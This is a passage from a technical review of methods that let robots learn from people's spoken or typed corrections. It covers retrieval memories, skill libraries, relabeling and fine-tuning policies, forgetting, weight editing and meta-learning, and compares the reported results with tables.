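To fill the store, Christie and colleagues had 20 people watch a simulated arm attempt 20 tasks and interrupt it with corrections in their own words. Each session lasted half an hour, and each participant continued where the last one had stopped. After a correction, the robot tried the step again with the new entry available. The first pass through all the tasks took 13 participants, the second took four and the third took three. Earlier participants' corrections therefore seem to have helped the robot in later sessions, though there was no comparison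 group without the store. Tasks needed between two corrections (picking up the left can) and 37 (seasoning food).

The researchers then tested five held-out tasks: placing an apple on the table, pouring from a can, closing a bottle, emptying a cabinet and putting food in an oven. Some closely resemble tasks in the 20-task training set, which included opening a bottle, emptying a fridge and putting food in a microwave. The test therefore measures transfer to similar tasks more than to unfamiliar ones.

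In simulation, where the robot received no corrections on the held-out tasks, MEMO succeeded in 78% of attempts. The next-best method, apparently MEMO without clustering, reached 42%, and a version with no memory reached 40%. The researchers also tested DROC–V, an adaptation of DROC that stores the same corrections but has no code templates, general advice or clustering. Its result is uncertain because the paper's text gives 28% and a caption gives 40%, and a later version from June 2026 still contains both. The other numbers also need caution. The 78% and 42% must come from some other number of runs than five attempts at each of five tasks, which can produce only multiples of 4%. The paper also gives a score of about 30% in one place for an empty store, which should be equivalent to the version with no memory.

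None of these discrepancies is large enough to remove MEMO's lead, but they matter for smaller gaps, such as the gap of about two points between an unmerged memory and no memory at all. If the 28% for DROC–V is right, storing corrections without merging them made the robot worse at new tasks. The learning curves also suggest that merging helps. With clustering, success climbed toward 80% as people added corrections, while the two systems without clustering leveled off.

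Irrelevant entries in a robot's memory can hurt its performance. On the "pour the can" task, MEMO succeeded in 40% of simulated attempts without clustering and 100% with it. When the researchers inspected the memory, they found that clustering had removed entries that were unrelated to pouring but that the search could still retrieve. Without clustering, the model had been writing code around advice meant for other tasks.

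In the last test, the researchers moved the store from the simulation to a real Franka arm, using the same control functions. The arm attempted each held-out task five times, and a person could give up to five corrections per attempt. The success rates below count attempts that succeeded with corrections, so the average number of corrections per attempt, in brackets, is at least as informative.

| Held-out task | MEMO | MEMO without clustering | DROC–V | Fine-tuned π0.5 |
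|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place the apple on the table | 100% (0.2) | 100% (0.6) | 80% (1.4) | 20% |
| Pour the can | 100% (0.2) | 100% (1.2) | 60% (1.8) | 20% |
| Close the bottle | 100% (1.0) | 100% (2.0) | 80% (2.2) | 0% |
| Empty the cabinet | 80% (2.8) | 80% (3.2) | 60% (3.8) | 0% |
| Put the food in the oven | 60% (3.4) | 40% (4.0) | 20% (4.6) | 20% |
| Average | 88% (1.52) | 84% (2.2) | 60% (2.76) | 12% |

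The paper's text attributes 2.76 corrections to MEMO without clustering. However, the individual task results average 2.76 for DROC–V and 2.2 for MEMO without clustering, so the table is more reliable than the text.

On the real arm, clustering produced only one more success in 25 attempts, but it cut the number of corrections by almost a third. Pouring from the can worked every time with or without clustering, but without it the robot needed 1.2 corrections per attempt instead of 0.2, so the person was making up for the bad entries.

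The comparison with π0.5, a VLA, is hard to interpret because the results list no corrections for it, while people could correct the other systems during an attempt. Christie and colleagues trained π0.5 on real demonstrations of all 25 tasks, including the five in the test, and it still succeeded in only three of 25 attempts. The comparison between MEMO and DROC–V is fairer, since both had the same stored corrections and could receive new ones.

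Merging code without corrections seems to help less. In *SkillComposer*, Woods and Seifi (2026) let a system for programming a simulated care robot search its accepted programs for repeated sequences of function calls and turn them into macros, such as one that moves and places an object. A second language model checks each program before it runs. Adding macros to this setup cut the average program for multi-step planning tasks from 13.1 calls to 6.2 and raised success from 68% to 76%, but success on spatial reasoning tasks fell from 76% to 40%. Without the checking model, macros hardly changed the success rate. This makes sense because a macro only shortens a sequence that the model could already write, while a correction can give the model new information, such as that the gripper hit the table.

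### A general skill from one correction

ARCHITECT writes skills from individual corrections instead of waiting for similar ones to accumulate. It controls a Franka arm with a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs using tools such as functions for detecting objects, planning grasps and moving until the gripper meets resistance. Chen and colleagues require the agent to build its program from short named parts, so that a correction can change one part without affecting the others. When a person corrects the robot, the agent uses the record of what the program did to find the relevant code, then writes a skill and adds it to a library.

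One participant told the robot to "keep moving down until the pasta box is touching the shelf", and not to let go too high or finish while still holding the box. The agent turned this into a skill for placing any object on a shelf, table or tray whose exact height is uncertain. The gripper moves down by up to 25 cm, stops when it detects a force of about 5 newtons, opens, and then retreats. The skill includes a description of when to use it, sample code and a list of mistakes to avoid.

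MEMO would have saved a paraphrase of that remark and left most of the generalizing to the later merge. ARCHITECT generalizes at once, using what the language model already knows about placing things. The resulting skill includes trays and recommends slightly higher force for soft surfaces, though the person mentioned neither. This can make the correction useful the same day, but how widely it applies then depends on the model's guess from a single case.

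Chen and colleagues tested the library with six people and two tasks, placing a cup upright on a table and a pasta box upright on a shelf. They chose these tasks because both can fail in similar ways, such as when the robot lets the object slip, doesn't lift it clear of obstacles or puts it down too hard. With an empty library, participants had to step in an average of 4.67 times per trial. With a library from their own previous session, that fell to 0.83, and three of the six didn't need to correct the robot at all.

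The researchers also had the robot attempt the pasta box task without help. It failed for all six participants when the library was empty and succeeded for four when the library contained the skills from the cup task. This is clearer evidence of transfer than the drop in corrections, because nobody could correct the robot during the attempt. However, the two tasks were closely related, and the library held no skills from unrelated tasks that could have interfered.

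The two failures came from participants who had given only one correction on the cup task. A third participant who had given one correction succeeded, as did all three who had given more. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to the grasp planner, whose results vary from run to run. If the robot happens to grasp the cup well, nobody corrects the grasp, and the library contains nothing about grasping when the pasta box slips. Doing well on the first task can therefore leave the robot less prepared for the next. MEMO partly addresses this by saving code from successes too, but a lucky grasp would produce a template that looks as good as any other.

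### Loading every skill or only a selection

ARCHITECT puts its whole library into the model's prompt, whereas MEMO selects entries by similarity. Loading everything means that no relevant skill in the library is left out, and it worked in the study with six people. But each of those libraries held only what one person had taught the robot in one session.

Research on software agents suggests what happens as a skill library grows. These agents' skills are named files of instructions for a type of task, each with a short description. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills*, tested fairly small language models on libraries of 5 to 100 skills. With the full text of every skill in the prompt, the largest model, Qwen3-14B, always found the right skill in a library of 5, but did so in only 13% of runs with a library of 50. The 50-skill prompt filled less than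 half of the available space, so lack of room doesn't explain the failure. With 100 skills, the text no longer fit.

They also tried showing the model only the skills' names and descriptions, and loading a skill's full text when the model asked for it. Qwen3-14B then succeeded in 72% of runs with 50 skills and in all runs with 100. But a model with 8 billion parameters did worse with this method on a library of 20 skills. The method also needs an extra request to the model, which in one comparison raised the time per task from 1.75 to 2.01 seconds, a small delay for an arm that takes several seconds to open a drawer.

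Stronger models can handle more skills, but they also have a limit. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) puts it at roughly 50 to 100 skills for the GPT models it covers. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Selection stayed accurate with 16 to 64 skills, got worse at around 128 and dropped sharply at 256, unless the designers grouped the skills into a hierarchy or added instructions for telling them apart. The skills were synthetic, and the experiment measured only whether the model chose correctly. A robot's skills mostly concern grasping, moving and placing, so they may be more alike, and a model may start to confuse them at a smaller number.

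An agent that relies on descriptions alone can also fail to load the skills it needs. In *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026), agents that had to choose skills while working on a task loaded fewer of them as irrelevant skills were added to the library, and sometimes loaded none. They rarely picked a wrong skill instead. When the same models only had to choose skills, they still found 73.9% of the right ones in the full library. Robot builders should therefore make selection a separate step before the model plans or writes code, as MEMO and DROC do.

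A similarity search returns entries that resemble what the robot is about to do, so those other than the best match are the hardest kind to ignore. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B could disregard easy and medium distractors but not the hardest ones, and the irrelevant advice in "Pour the can" similarly hurt a robot's performance. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* recommends merging near-duplicate skills or making them more distinct before adding more. For a small library, loading everything is simpler. Once there are several dozen skills, a builder probably needs both selection and merging, and Woods and Seifi likewise expect their system to need retrieval as its macro collection grows.

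Finding the right skill doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight 2026 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 177 software tasks, each with a relevant skill. Even when the models loaded the skill, none averaged above 0.638 out of 1 for carrying out its steps. MEMO's templates and ARCHITECT's skills could have the same problem, because in both systems the model reads them and then writes its own code. A SkillComposer macro always expands into the same sequence of calls, so the model can't skip a step within it, but it also can't add one when needed, such as lifting a sticking drawer slightly before pulling.

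## Relabeling the corrected episode and fine-tuning the policy

In all the systems so far, a language model has to find a stored entry, read it and act on it, and any of these steps can fail. OLAF, by Liu and colleagues, avoids these steps while the robot is working because it trains the correction into the policy's weights. The policy is a neural network with about 19 million parameters that turns camera images and the arm's position into movements. The policy takes no text input, so OLAF first has to convert a sentence like "move to the left" into examples of movement.

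### From a stopped robot to training data

The robot attempts a task while a person watches. When the person thinks the attempt will fail, they press a stop button and type what the robot should have done. In one example, the robot is supposed to put the tomato sauce in a basket but drifts to the right, and the person types, "you should move to your left".

The person gives one sentence at the end of a recording that can contain hundreds of movements, and OLAF has to identify which of them were wrong. Liu and colleagues reason that people take one to two seconds to notice a mistake and react, so they treat the last 15 time steps, about two seconds, as the mistake and leave the rest of the recording unchanged. A fixed window won't suit every user. If someone lets the robot approach the wrong object for ten seconds before stopping it, about eight seconds of the mistake stay in the training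 data as good behavior.

GPT-4 then chooses a better action. Its prompt gives the positions and angles of the gripper and the objects as whole numbers, along with the task description, the user's words and a short list of possible moves, but no camera images. Each move changes only one thing, such as the gripper's height or rotation. In a separate request, GPT-4 decides whether the user's words concern opening or closing the gripper.

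OLAF adds the chosen move δ to what the robot did at every step of the window:

âₜ = aₜ + δ, for t = T − K, …, T − 1,

where T is the moment of the stop, K is 15, aₜ is the robot's original action and âₜ is the new one.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, the robot's task is to pick up a square nut by its handle and put it on a peg. The gripper is open at (−7, 7, 97), and the handle is at (−16, 13, 83). The first number increases toward the front, the second toward the right and the third upward. The user tells the robot not to close the gripper yet and to "move backwards to aim at the handle first". GPT-4 picks a move of 20 units backward, with the gripper open. This is 0.2 in the policy's units, about the size of an average movement.

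Suppose (with invented numbers) that at one step in the window the robot was moving forward by 0.10 and down by 0.30 while closing its gripper. The new action moves it backward by 0.10 (0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10) and still down by 0.30, with the gripper open. The other 14 steps get the same shift of −0.20.

The handle is 9 units behind the gripper, 6 to its right and 14 below it, so moving right or down would also have brought the gripper closer. The user's word "backwards" determined the direction and made up for an error by GPT-4, which wrote in its reasoning that the handle was to the left.

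On the square nut task, Liu and colleagues reached 59.0% success by adding the chosen move to the original action and 54.0% by replacing the action with the move. Success was 49.3% when GPT-4 wrote its own action from scratch and 41.0% with no relabeling. This fits the idea that a skill-level correction describes a difference from what the robot was doing. Asking GPT-4 about each of the 15 steps separately raised success only slightly, to 60.7%, and took about 15 times as many requests.

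Finally, OLAF combines the relabeled episodes with the demonstrations that trained the original policy, and trains the policy to imitate all of them:

max over π of E₍ₕ,ₐ₎[log π(a | h)]

Here h is the recent history of observations and actions, a is the action that followed it in the combined data, and E is the average over those data. Training makes each recorded action more likely when the robot sees a similar history. The user's sentence doesn't appear in the formula and affects the policy only through the actions GPT-4 chose because of it.

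### How much the words contributed

Liu and colleagues tested OLAF on four simulated tasks, training a separate policy for each. They started with 50 demonstrations per task and then collected attempts by the robot, though their paper gives both 50 and 100 as the number of attempts. A computer science student with no robotics experience wrote the corrections. The baseline policy was trained on the same recordings without relabeling, so it also imitated the robot's mistakes.

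| Training data | Moving a can | Threading | Square nut | Coffee machine | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's original actions | 73.6% | 53.3% | 41.0% | 16.0% | 46.0% |
| Relabeled without the user's words | 81.3% | 51.0% | 44.0% | 45.3% | 55.4% |
| Relabeled with short corrections | 82.6% | 51.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% | 57.4% |
| Relabeled with detailed corrections | 84.6% | 60.5% | 59.0% | 51.0% | 63.8% |

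Detailed corrections, which name a direction, raised mean success by 17.8 points. When GPT-4 relabeled the same episodes without seeing the user's words, the gain was 9.4 points, or 53% of the total, so the words added about 8.4 points. Short corrections such as "Move closer to the cup" added only 2.0 points over relabeling without the words, probably because GPT-4 could already tell from the task description that the gripper had to reach the cup.

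Most of the gain from relabeling without the user's words came from the coffee machine task. On the other three tasks, this relabeling added 2.8 points on average, and the detailed corrections added another 9.3. The share of the gain that comes from the words therefore depends heavily on the task, and four tasks are too few to estimate a typical share.

Even the version without words used some help from the person, who marked where the mistake was by pressing the stop button. GPT-4 also had exact object positions from the simulator and a handwritten description of the task's stages. A model without those advantages may do much worse. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 mini to write corrections after watching videos of failed attempts. Its corrections fixed none of the failures in up to ten tries each, while sentences written by the researchers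 fixed 65 of 139 on familiar tasks. The researchers call their prompt naive, so a better one might narrow the gap.

OLAF might look less effective against a stricter baseline. The baseline policy imitates its own mistakes, which makes it easy to beat, and Liu and colleagues didn't test a policy whose training data left out the last two seconds. They came closer in tests where a person also took over the arm after the stop. In those tests, relabeling raised mean success on the four tasks from 81.3% to 86.0% when all the data had equal weight. Sirius, an earlier method that gives little weight to the moments before an intervention, reached 87.4%, and adding relabeling based on the verbal corrections raised that by about one point, to 88.3%.

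On a real Franka arm, both the baseline and OLAF learned from physical interventions, so there is no real-arm result for language corrections alone. OLAF put two items in a bin in 25 of 34 trials (73.5%), compared with 12 (35.3%) for the baseline. On a task with a drawer and a basket, OLAF succeeded in 24 of 34 trials (70.6%) and the baseline in 18 (52.9%). Liu and colleagues trained each policy only once, and the second difference is small enough to be chance. They noticed that if the robot had dropped an object during an attempt, the baseline learned to drop it again, while OLAF had replaced that action before training.

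These tests all measure persistence, not transfer between tasks, because Liu and colleagues corrected, retrained and tested each policy on the same task. The policy takes no instruction, so a user couldn't have asked it to do a different one.

### What changing the weights offers and costs

The main advantage of relabeling and fine-tuning is that the policy can learn from the images when a correction applies. In Liu and colleagues' "left" example, the policy trains on images in which the gripper is to the right of the goal, each paired with a movement to the left.

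CorrectVLA, a system from Kwon and colleagues, skips this step and leaves the VLA's weights unchanged. It turns a sentence into a short push on the robot's movements, with a direction, a size and a time window, and replays that push in later attempts whether or not it is needed. On a task that involves putting a mug in a microwave, replaying the push in all 50 attempts fixed 5 of the 9 that had failed and broke 8 of the 41 that had succeeded. A policy trained on relabeled images could in principle leave the successful attempts alone, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same tasks.

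Replaying a push works when the robot makes the same error every time. After Kwon and colleagues moved the base of a real robot, π0.5 kept missing its grasps, and a one-sentence correction in each run raised success with familiar objects from 10 of 30 to 30 of 30. This took under two minutes of a person's time and no training. But they also found that errors in how far or how hard to move made up less than a quarter of the failing instructions for the two VLAs they studied. Most of the rest involved the wrong object or a misread instruction, which a push can't fix.

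The second benefit of changing the weights is speed. According to Liu and colleagues, a request to a language model takes one to five seconds, while a step of their policy takes under a tenth of a second. OLAF makes its requests before retraining, so they never delay the arm.

The costs are considerable:

- Retraining takes 500,000 steps for each policy, even though the network is small.
- GPT-4 needs the objects' positions in text. The simulator supplied them exactly, and on the real arm the researchers used software that estimates the position and angle of objects.
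- Someone has to write a prompt for each task that describes its stages.
- Nobody can easily delete one correction. With a text memory, a user who changes their mind can erase an entry. Here the builder has to remove the episode and retrain from an earlier version of the policy, and can't read the weights to check that the correction has gone.

Fine-tuning on verbal feedback can also teach a model to apply that feedback too widely (see "Deciding how far a correction should apply").

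### Retraining the part that gives the instructions

OLAF needs object positions and a list of moves because it has to turn words into motion. A two-level robot like Hi Robot can avoid this because its upper level outputs words, so a correction is already in the right form for training.

In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) built such a system for a two-armed robot. A high-level policy uses camera images to issue an instruction every four seconds, and a low-level policy moves the arms. When a person speaks a correction, it temporarily replaces the high-level policy's instruction. The robot saves the correction with the images, starting two seconds before the interruption to allow for reaction time. The researchers then fine-tuned the high-level policy on these pairs and all its original data, and kept the low-level policy frozen.

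Each task has two or three stages, such as packing one, two and then three items. The table gives the range of improvement over the stages, with 20 trials per condition.

| Task | Success on the final stage before any corrections | Gain while a person corrects the robot | Gain after fine-tuning, with nobody correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing three items into a small bag | 0% | 25 to 50 points | 20 to 45 points |
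| Making a bag of trail mix | 20% | 30 to 45 points | 15 to 20 points |
| Cleaning gummy candies off a plate | 60% | 15 to 25 points | 15 to 25 points |

Fine-tuning changed when the robot used skills it already had. The low-level policy could already follow commands like "rotate the right gripper clockwise", because its training data included such movements, but the high-level policy rarely issued them. Afterward it issued commands to open the gripper wider before retrying a grasp, or to wipe the parts of the plate the robot had missed. A correction won't work, either during the task or after fine-tuning, if it requires a movement the low-level policy can't make.

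Shi and colleagues tested the same three tasks on which they had collected corrections, so their results are also evidence of persistence. This evidence is stronger than OLAF's in one way, because the robots were real and the only new training signal was what people said.

Physical Intelligence has since used a similar method for tasks that its robots had not practiced. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA that a person can talk through a new task one step at a time, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The researchers then fine-tuned a high-level policy on the recorded instructions. On five tasks, the robot working alone roughly matched its performance with a live coach, and nobody had to steer the arm to provide data. The coach mostly tells the robot the next step before it goes wrong, but learning from "open the air fryer" is much the same as learning from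 a correction such as "you should open the drawer first." The five tasks were again ones that people had coached.

*CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) goes further and removes the separate high-level policy once training ends. The experiments used simulated kitchen tasks in which a robot completes part of the job and then stalls. When the robot continued from a stalled state under the same instruction, it made no more progress in 97% of trials. Naming the next step made it 4.6 times as likely to complete that step. A general vision-language model did the coaching, so the robot wasn't learning from people, but the instructions resemble plan-level corrections.

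Tao and colleagues kept only the coached attempts that succeeded, and replaced the coach's instructions in the recordings with the original request. An attempt in which the coach had said "Turn on the front right burner of the stove" became an example of warming a croissant. They fine-tuned the robot's policy on these recordings mixed with older human demonstrations, which made up 80% of the training samples. The policy's success rate without a coach rose from 47.4% to 59.3% on 18 tasks in kitchens that weren't in its training data. Adding the same amount of human demonstrations instead raised it to only 49.4%.

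When the researchers left the coach's words in the recordings, success reached only 51.7%. The policy had presumably learned what to do when someone says "turn on the burner", but the user asks for a warm croissant. Anyone who fine-tunes a VLA on corrected episodes should therefore label them with the request the user will make next time. The evaluation used the same 18 tasks as training, so it shows transfer to new layouts but not to new tasks.

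Using the coach during the test without fine-tuning lowered success to 41.9%, because the coach rescued some attempts but interrupted others that would have succeeded. Tao and colleagues trained only on successful attempts, which kept the useful advice and removed most of the harmful advice. A simulator reported which attempts succeeded, so a robot in a home would need another way to detect success.

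The "talk-and-tweak" method in *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sounds similar but doesn't learn from speech. A person nudges the arm with a hand controller, and a fixed rule writes the matching words, so a nudge of more than a millimeter to the right becomes "move right". The robot reached 100% success on three tasks with bolts after 101 minutes of training. Its lasting improvement came from the nudges and its own practice, while the generated words taught a second part of the policy to follow spoken adjustments.

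### Whether new corrections erase old skills

A neural network uses the same weights for all its skills, so training it on a correction to one task can worsen its performance on another. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. OLAF's experiments couldn't reveal this problem because each policy learned only one task.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), whose corresponding author, Huihan Liu, also led the work on OLAF, measures how much VLAs forget when they learn ten tasks one after another. Let c(k, τ) be the success rate on task k after the policy has trained on every task up to τ. Forgetting of task k is the average drop c(k, k) − c(k, τ) over all later tasks τ. A score of 0 means no average drop in success, 0.7 means success fell by 70 percentage points on average, and a negative score means success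 on the old task improved.

The researchers compared training on each new task alone with training that also replayed 1,000 stored samples from each earlier task, about 20% of that task's data.

| Model and set of tasks | Forgetting when training on the new task only | Forgetting when replaying some old data |
|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO Object | 0.696 | −0.007 |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO Object | 0.752 | 0.004 |
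| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.562 | −0.070 |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO-10 | 0.758 | 0.082 |

Without old data, the VLAs forgot most of what they had learned, so the resistance to forgetting in the study's title depends on replay. With replay, they did much better than small networks trained from scratch, which are closer to OLAF's policy. When the researchers stored only 2% of the old data, forgetting was around 0.1 to 0.2 for the VLAs and 0.4 to 0.5 for the small networks. At 0.2%, all the models forgot nearly everything.

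When retrained on a task it had forgotten, π0 regained its best performance in 6% to 11% of the original training steps. But on three of the four sets of tasks, a small network needed more steps to relearn a task than to learn it the first time. The retraining used the task's full data, so a builder who wants to repair a forgotten skill this way needs to have kept that data.

*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) also reports severe forgetting in tests on physical robots when VLAs train on one set of real demonstrations after another. Replaying old data, together with careful scaling of the action values, preserved the earlier skills.

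How much a policy forgets also depends on the type of training. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), VLAs learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a robot for its own successful attempts, and forgot little even without special precautions. When the team switched to imitation, the VLAs forgot a lot. The researchers' explanation is that imitation pushes the policy toward the actions in the data even if it was very unlikely to take them before, while reinforcement learning works with actions the policy already tries. OLAF uses imitation, and its relabeled actions differ from the robot's own by design, so it probably carries the higher risk of forgetting. CoachSI also uses imitation, but the movements it imitates came from the policy itself.

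OLAF, *Yell At Your Robot* and CoachSI all mix old data into the training, which fits these findings. Whoever does the fine-tuning therefore needs the old data, which the buyer of a robot with a proprietary VLA may not have. The forgetting studies all taught robots whole tasks, by demonstration or reinforcement learning, and none used corrections, so it is still unclear how much old data a robot would need after fifty small corrections over a year.

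### Editing the weights without retraining

Two recent projects change a VLA's weights directly, which avoids retraining and could make a fix easier to undo. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) worked with π0.5 in simulation. When told to put a cube and then a banana in a bowl, the policy usually picked up the cube and dropped it on the way. It mostly succeeded when the instruction was "Put the cube in the bowl then put the banana in the bowl". Abbas and Seraj wanted it to respond to the first wording as it did to the second.

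They recorded what went into and came out of a layer of the network under both wordings, and changed the layer's weights by

ΔW = Kᵀ(KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹V

Each row of K is an input to the layer under the original wording. The matching row of V is the difference that the better wording makes to the layer's output. The formula gives a change ΔW for which K·ΔW ≈ V, so the original input now produces roughly the output that the better wording would have. The constant λ keeps the change small. The researchers did this for 17 layers, using six recorded mistakes and no training.

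On 128 new starting positions, successes with the original wording rose from 27 to 106. The edit also produced unplanned transfer to two other tasks, raising success on picking up eyeglasses from 22 to 44 of 64 attempts and on placing a cube to the left of a bowl from 8 to 36 of 64. Abbas and Seraj found no significant harm on 13 further tasks, but they could have missed small losses because about a third of the paired outcomes changed when they reran the same policy.

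Because ΔW is a separate set of numbers, a builder can subtract it to remove the fix, provided that no later edit relies on it. Fine-tuning can't be undone so simply. However, the editing method needs a wording that already works, and a user's correction may not supply one. Edits also didn't help with failures of vision or grasping.

*Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026) reports a similar limit. A language model edited 65 rows of the table that a robot policy uses to turn words into numbers, which raised success on the affected instructions from 74.3% to 87.5%. No outcome changed on 430 other instructions. The fine-tuning studies lack such a direct check for unwanted carryover. But in twelve of thirteen searches for fixes for other kinds of failure, the language model's edits didn't pass the researchers' checks, and the edit that passed in the thirteenth didn't hold up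 in a further test.

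## Training a policy in advance to follow corrections

Retrieval memory and fine-tuning both try to preserve the effect of a particular correction. What meta-learning leaves in the weights is a general skill at using corrections, which the policy gets by making attempts, receiving corrections and trying again on many training tasks. To see what this does and doesn't provide, write the policy as

π_θ(a | s, L, H),

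where a is the action, s the current state, L the instruction and θ the weights. H is the history: the corrections the person has given on this task so far, along with the attempts they refer to. Meta-learning chooses θ once, so that the policy improves quickly as H grows, and then leaves θ alone. Each new task starts with an empty H.

### How GPL practices

GPL, the 2018 system by Co-Reyes and colleagues, is a neural network with three modules. The instruction module turns the instruction into a vector, and the correction module does the same for the history. The policy module takes both vectors and the current state and outputs a probability for each possible action.

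The correction module computes

z = (1/n) · Σⱼ f(g(τⱼ), h(cⱼ)),

where τⱼ is the record of the j-th attempt, cⱼ is the correction that followed it, and n is the number of corrections so far. The networks g and h turn the attempt and the correction into vectors, and f combines the two.

The function f combines each correction with its attempt before the averaging, so the average can reflect what each correction referred to. Suppose a robot pushes a block too far to the right and is told "move a little left", then overshoots and is told "move a little right". Averaged on their own, the two corrections would largely cancel out. Combined with their attempts, both can indicate the same spot between the two places where the block ended up. The average loses the order of the corrections, so the latest one counts no more than the first.

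Training repeats the following cycle:

1. The policy attempts a training task with the instruction and an empty history.
2. An expert policy, which already performs that task almost perfectly, supplies the best action for every state the attempt passed through.
3. A program writes a correction for the attempt.
4. The policy tries again with the attempt and the correction in its history. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until it solves the task or reaches the maximum number of corrections.
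5. After a pass through all the training tasks, the policy learns to imitate the expert's actions, given the history it had at each point. The next cycle starts with the improved policy.

Step 2 resembles OLAF's relabeling, but because of the history, GPL learns what to do after a certain kind of failure and a certain correction, while OLAF's policy learns what to do in a certain position. GPL also practices on its own mistakes, which are the ones people would later correct. Its drawback is that it needs experts. Co-Reyes and colleagues trained them by reinforcement learning, which requires a reward function for every training task.

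On a new task, the policy has no expert and gets no further training. It tries the task, receives a correction, adds the attempt and the correction to its history, and tries again.

### What GPL achieved in two simulations

In the first simulation, an agent moves through a building with six rooms, each behind a door of a different color. It might be told to move a green triangle to a green square, but it can't tell from the instruction where to go, because it sees only a small area around itself and can't see through closed doors. Each task has five subgoals, such as entering the blue room and picking up the triangle. The correction is the first subgoal the agent failed to complete, so it is a plan-level correction. Co-Reyes and colleagues trained on 1,700 of the 3,240 possible lists of subgoals and tested on lists outside the training set.

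In the second, a gripper pushes one of three blocks to a target among five fixed obstacles. The instruction names only an obstacle near the target. Most corrections are skill-level, such as "Move a little left" or "Move closer to the pink block", and some name the block to push.

The scores below are averages on test tasks, and they measure progress, not the share of tasks completed. In the rooms, the score is the share of subgoals the agent reached. In block pushing, it is the fraction of the block's initial distance to the target that the robot closed.

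| What the policy received | Six rooms | Block pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only, policy trained without corrections | 7.5% | 64% |
| GPL, no corrections yet | 6.6% | 65% |
| GPL, 1 correction | 46% | 80% |
| GPL, 2 corrections | 65% | 84% |
| GPL, 3 corrections | 73% | 85% |
| GPL, 5 corrections | 82% | 90% |
| All the missing information at the start | 73% | 96% |

Plain instruction following did badly in the rooms because the instruction lacked necessary information, so that comparison doesn't show that GPL understood instructions better. In the fairer comparison in the last row, a policy given all five subgoals at once reached 73%, and GPL did better with five corrections, each given when needed. In block pushing, exact target coordinates still worked better than five corrections.

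When Co-Reyes and colleagues gave the policy only the latest correction instead of all of them, its score in the rooms after five corrections fell from 82% to 63%. The agent tended to forget what it had already done and undo its progress. Removing the records of past attempts lowered the score only to 77%. That makes sense for a correction like "enter the blue room", which means the same thing wherever the agent has been. "Move a little left" depends far more on the last attempt, but the researchers didn't repeat this test in block pushing.

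A program with access to the solution, rather than a person, generated the corrections from a hand-written grammar, and Co-Reyes and colleagues call the result "fake language". Each correction gave the agent the next piece of information it needed. With corrections such as "goal room is southwest", the agent completed 56% of subgoals after five corrections, but with vaguer remarks such as "you are in the wrong room" it completed 9%. OLAF similarly gained little from short corrections. Since people often give vague corrections, the 82% is probably optimistic for a robot that real users correct.

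### Predicting how a teaching session will go

Six years later, in *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) pursued the same goal with real people and a language model. Their model, Google's PaLM 2-S, writes code that scores outcomes, for example by rewarding the robot for bringing its gripper close to an apple. A motion planner then searches for movements that score highly. The user watches the result in a simulator and types what should change.

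The researchers recorded 35 people without robotics training as they taught five kinds of simulated robot, from a four-legged robot to an arm with a three-fingered hand. A session ended when the user judged that the robot had succeeded or failed, and users could give at most seven rounds of feedback. The researchers wrote each session as a sequence,

P, h₀, c₀, h₁, c₁, …, h_T, c_T, r,

where P describes the robot and its functions, h is what the person typed, c is the code the model wrote in response, and r is the person's verdict. They fine-tuned the model to continue such sequences, using 299 successful sessions and reworded copies of them. The model therefore learned to predict the person's next remarks as well as its own code.

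After each user message, the fine-tuned model generates eight possible continuations of the session. The system picks the one that ends in the fewest turns, runs only its first piece of code, and repeats this after the next message. Engineers call this kind of planning model predictive control, hence the name Language Model Predictive Control (LMPC).

In an invented example, the robot has pulled a drawer all the way out and the user types "not that far". In one continuation, the model writes code that pushes the drawer in by two centimeters, then predicts two more complaints. In another, its code pushes the drawer halfway in and the session ends. The system runs the code from the second continuation.

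The model's predictions about the user are optimistic because it was trained only on successful sessions. Any predicted session that ends therefore ends in success. Liang and colleagues tried including failed sessions in the training data, but performance got much worse.

They compared this method, LMPC-Rollouts, with three alternatives. LMPC-Skip learned to write a session's final code in its first response. The retrieval version used the original model and put similar recorded sessions into its prompt. Users didn't know which model they were teaching. These are the results on 27 tasks that weren't in the training data. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the success rate among sessions that the first response didn't solve.

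| Model | Success | Success on the first response | Success after at least one correction | Share of initial failures that corrections fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.4% | 17.5% | 21.9% | 27% |
| Original model with retrieval | 51.9% | 27.9% | 24.0% | 33% |
| LMPC-Skip | 59.4% | 41.7% | 17.8% | 31% |
| LMPC-Rollouts | 66.3% | 34.8% | 31.5% | 48% |

LMPC-Rollouts raised success by 26.9 points. Almost two thirds of that came from better first responses, before any corrections. The rest came from better use of corrections, which is closer to what meta-learning is meant to improve. When the first response failed, corrections led to success in 48% of sessions, up from 27%. LMPC-Skip was the best at first responses but hardly better than the original model at using corrections, which suggests that the model has to be trained on conversations to learn how to respond to corrections.

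In successful sessions, the average number of corrections also fell from about 1.4 to 0.9. Liang and colleagues report 2.4 and 1.9, but those figures count turns, including the first instruction. Even after training, users rated only 26.5% of the model's responses to their feedback as good, up from 18.1%.

### How far the skill transfers

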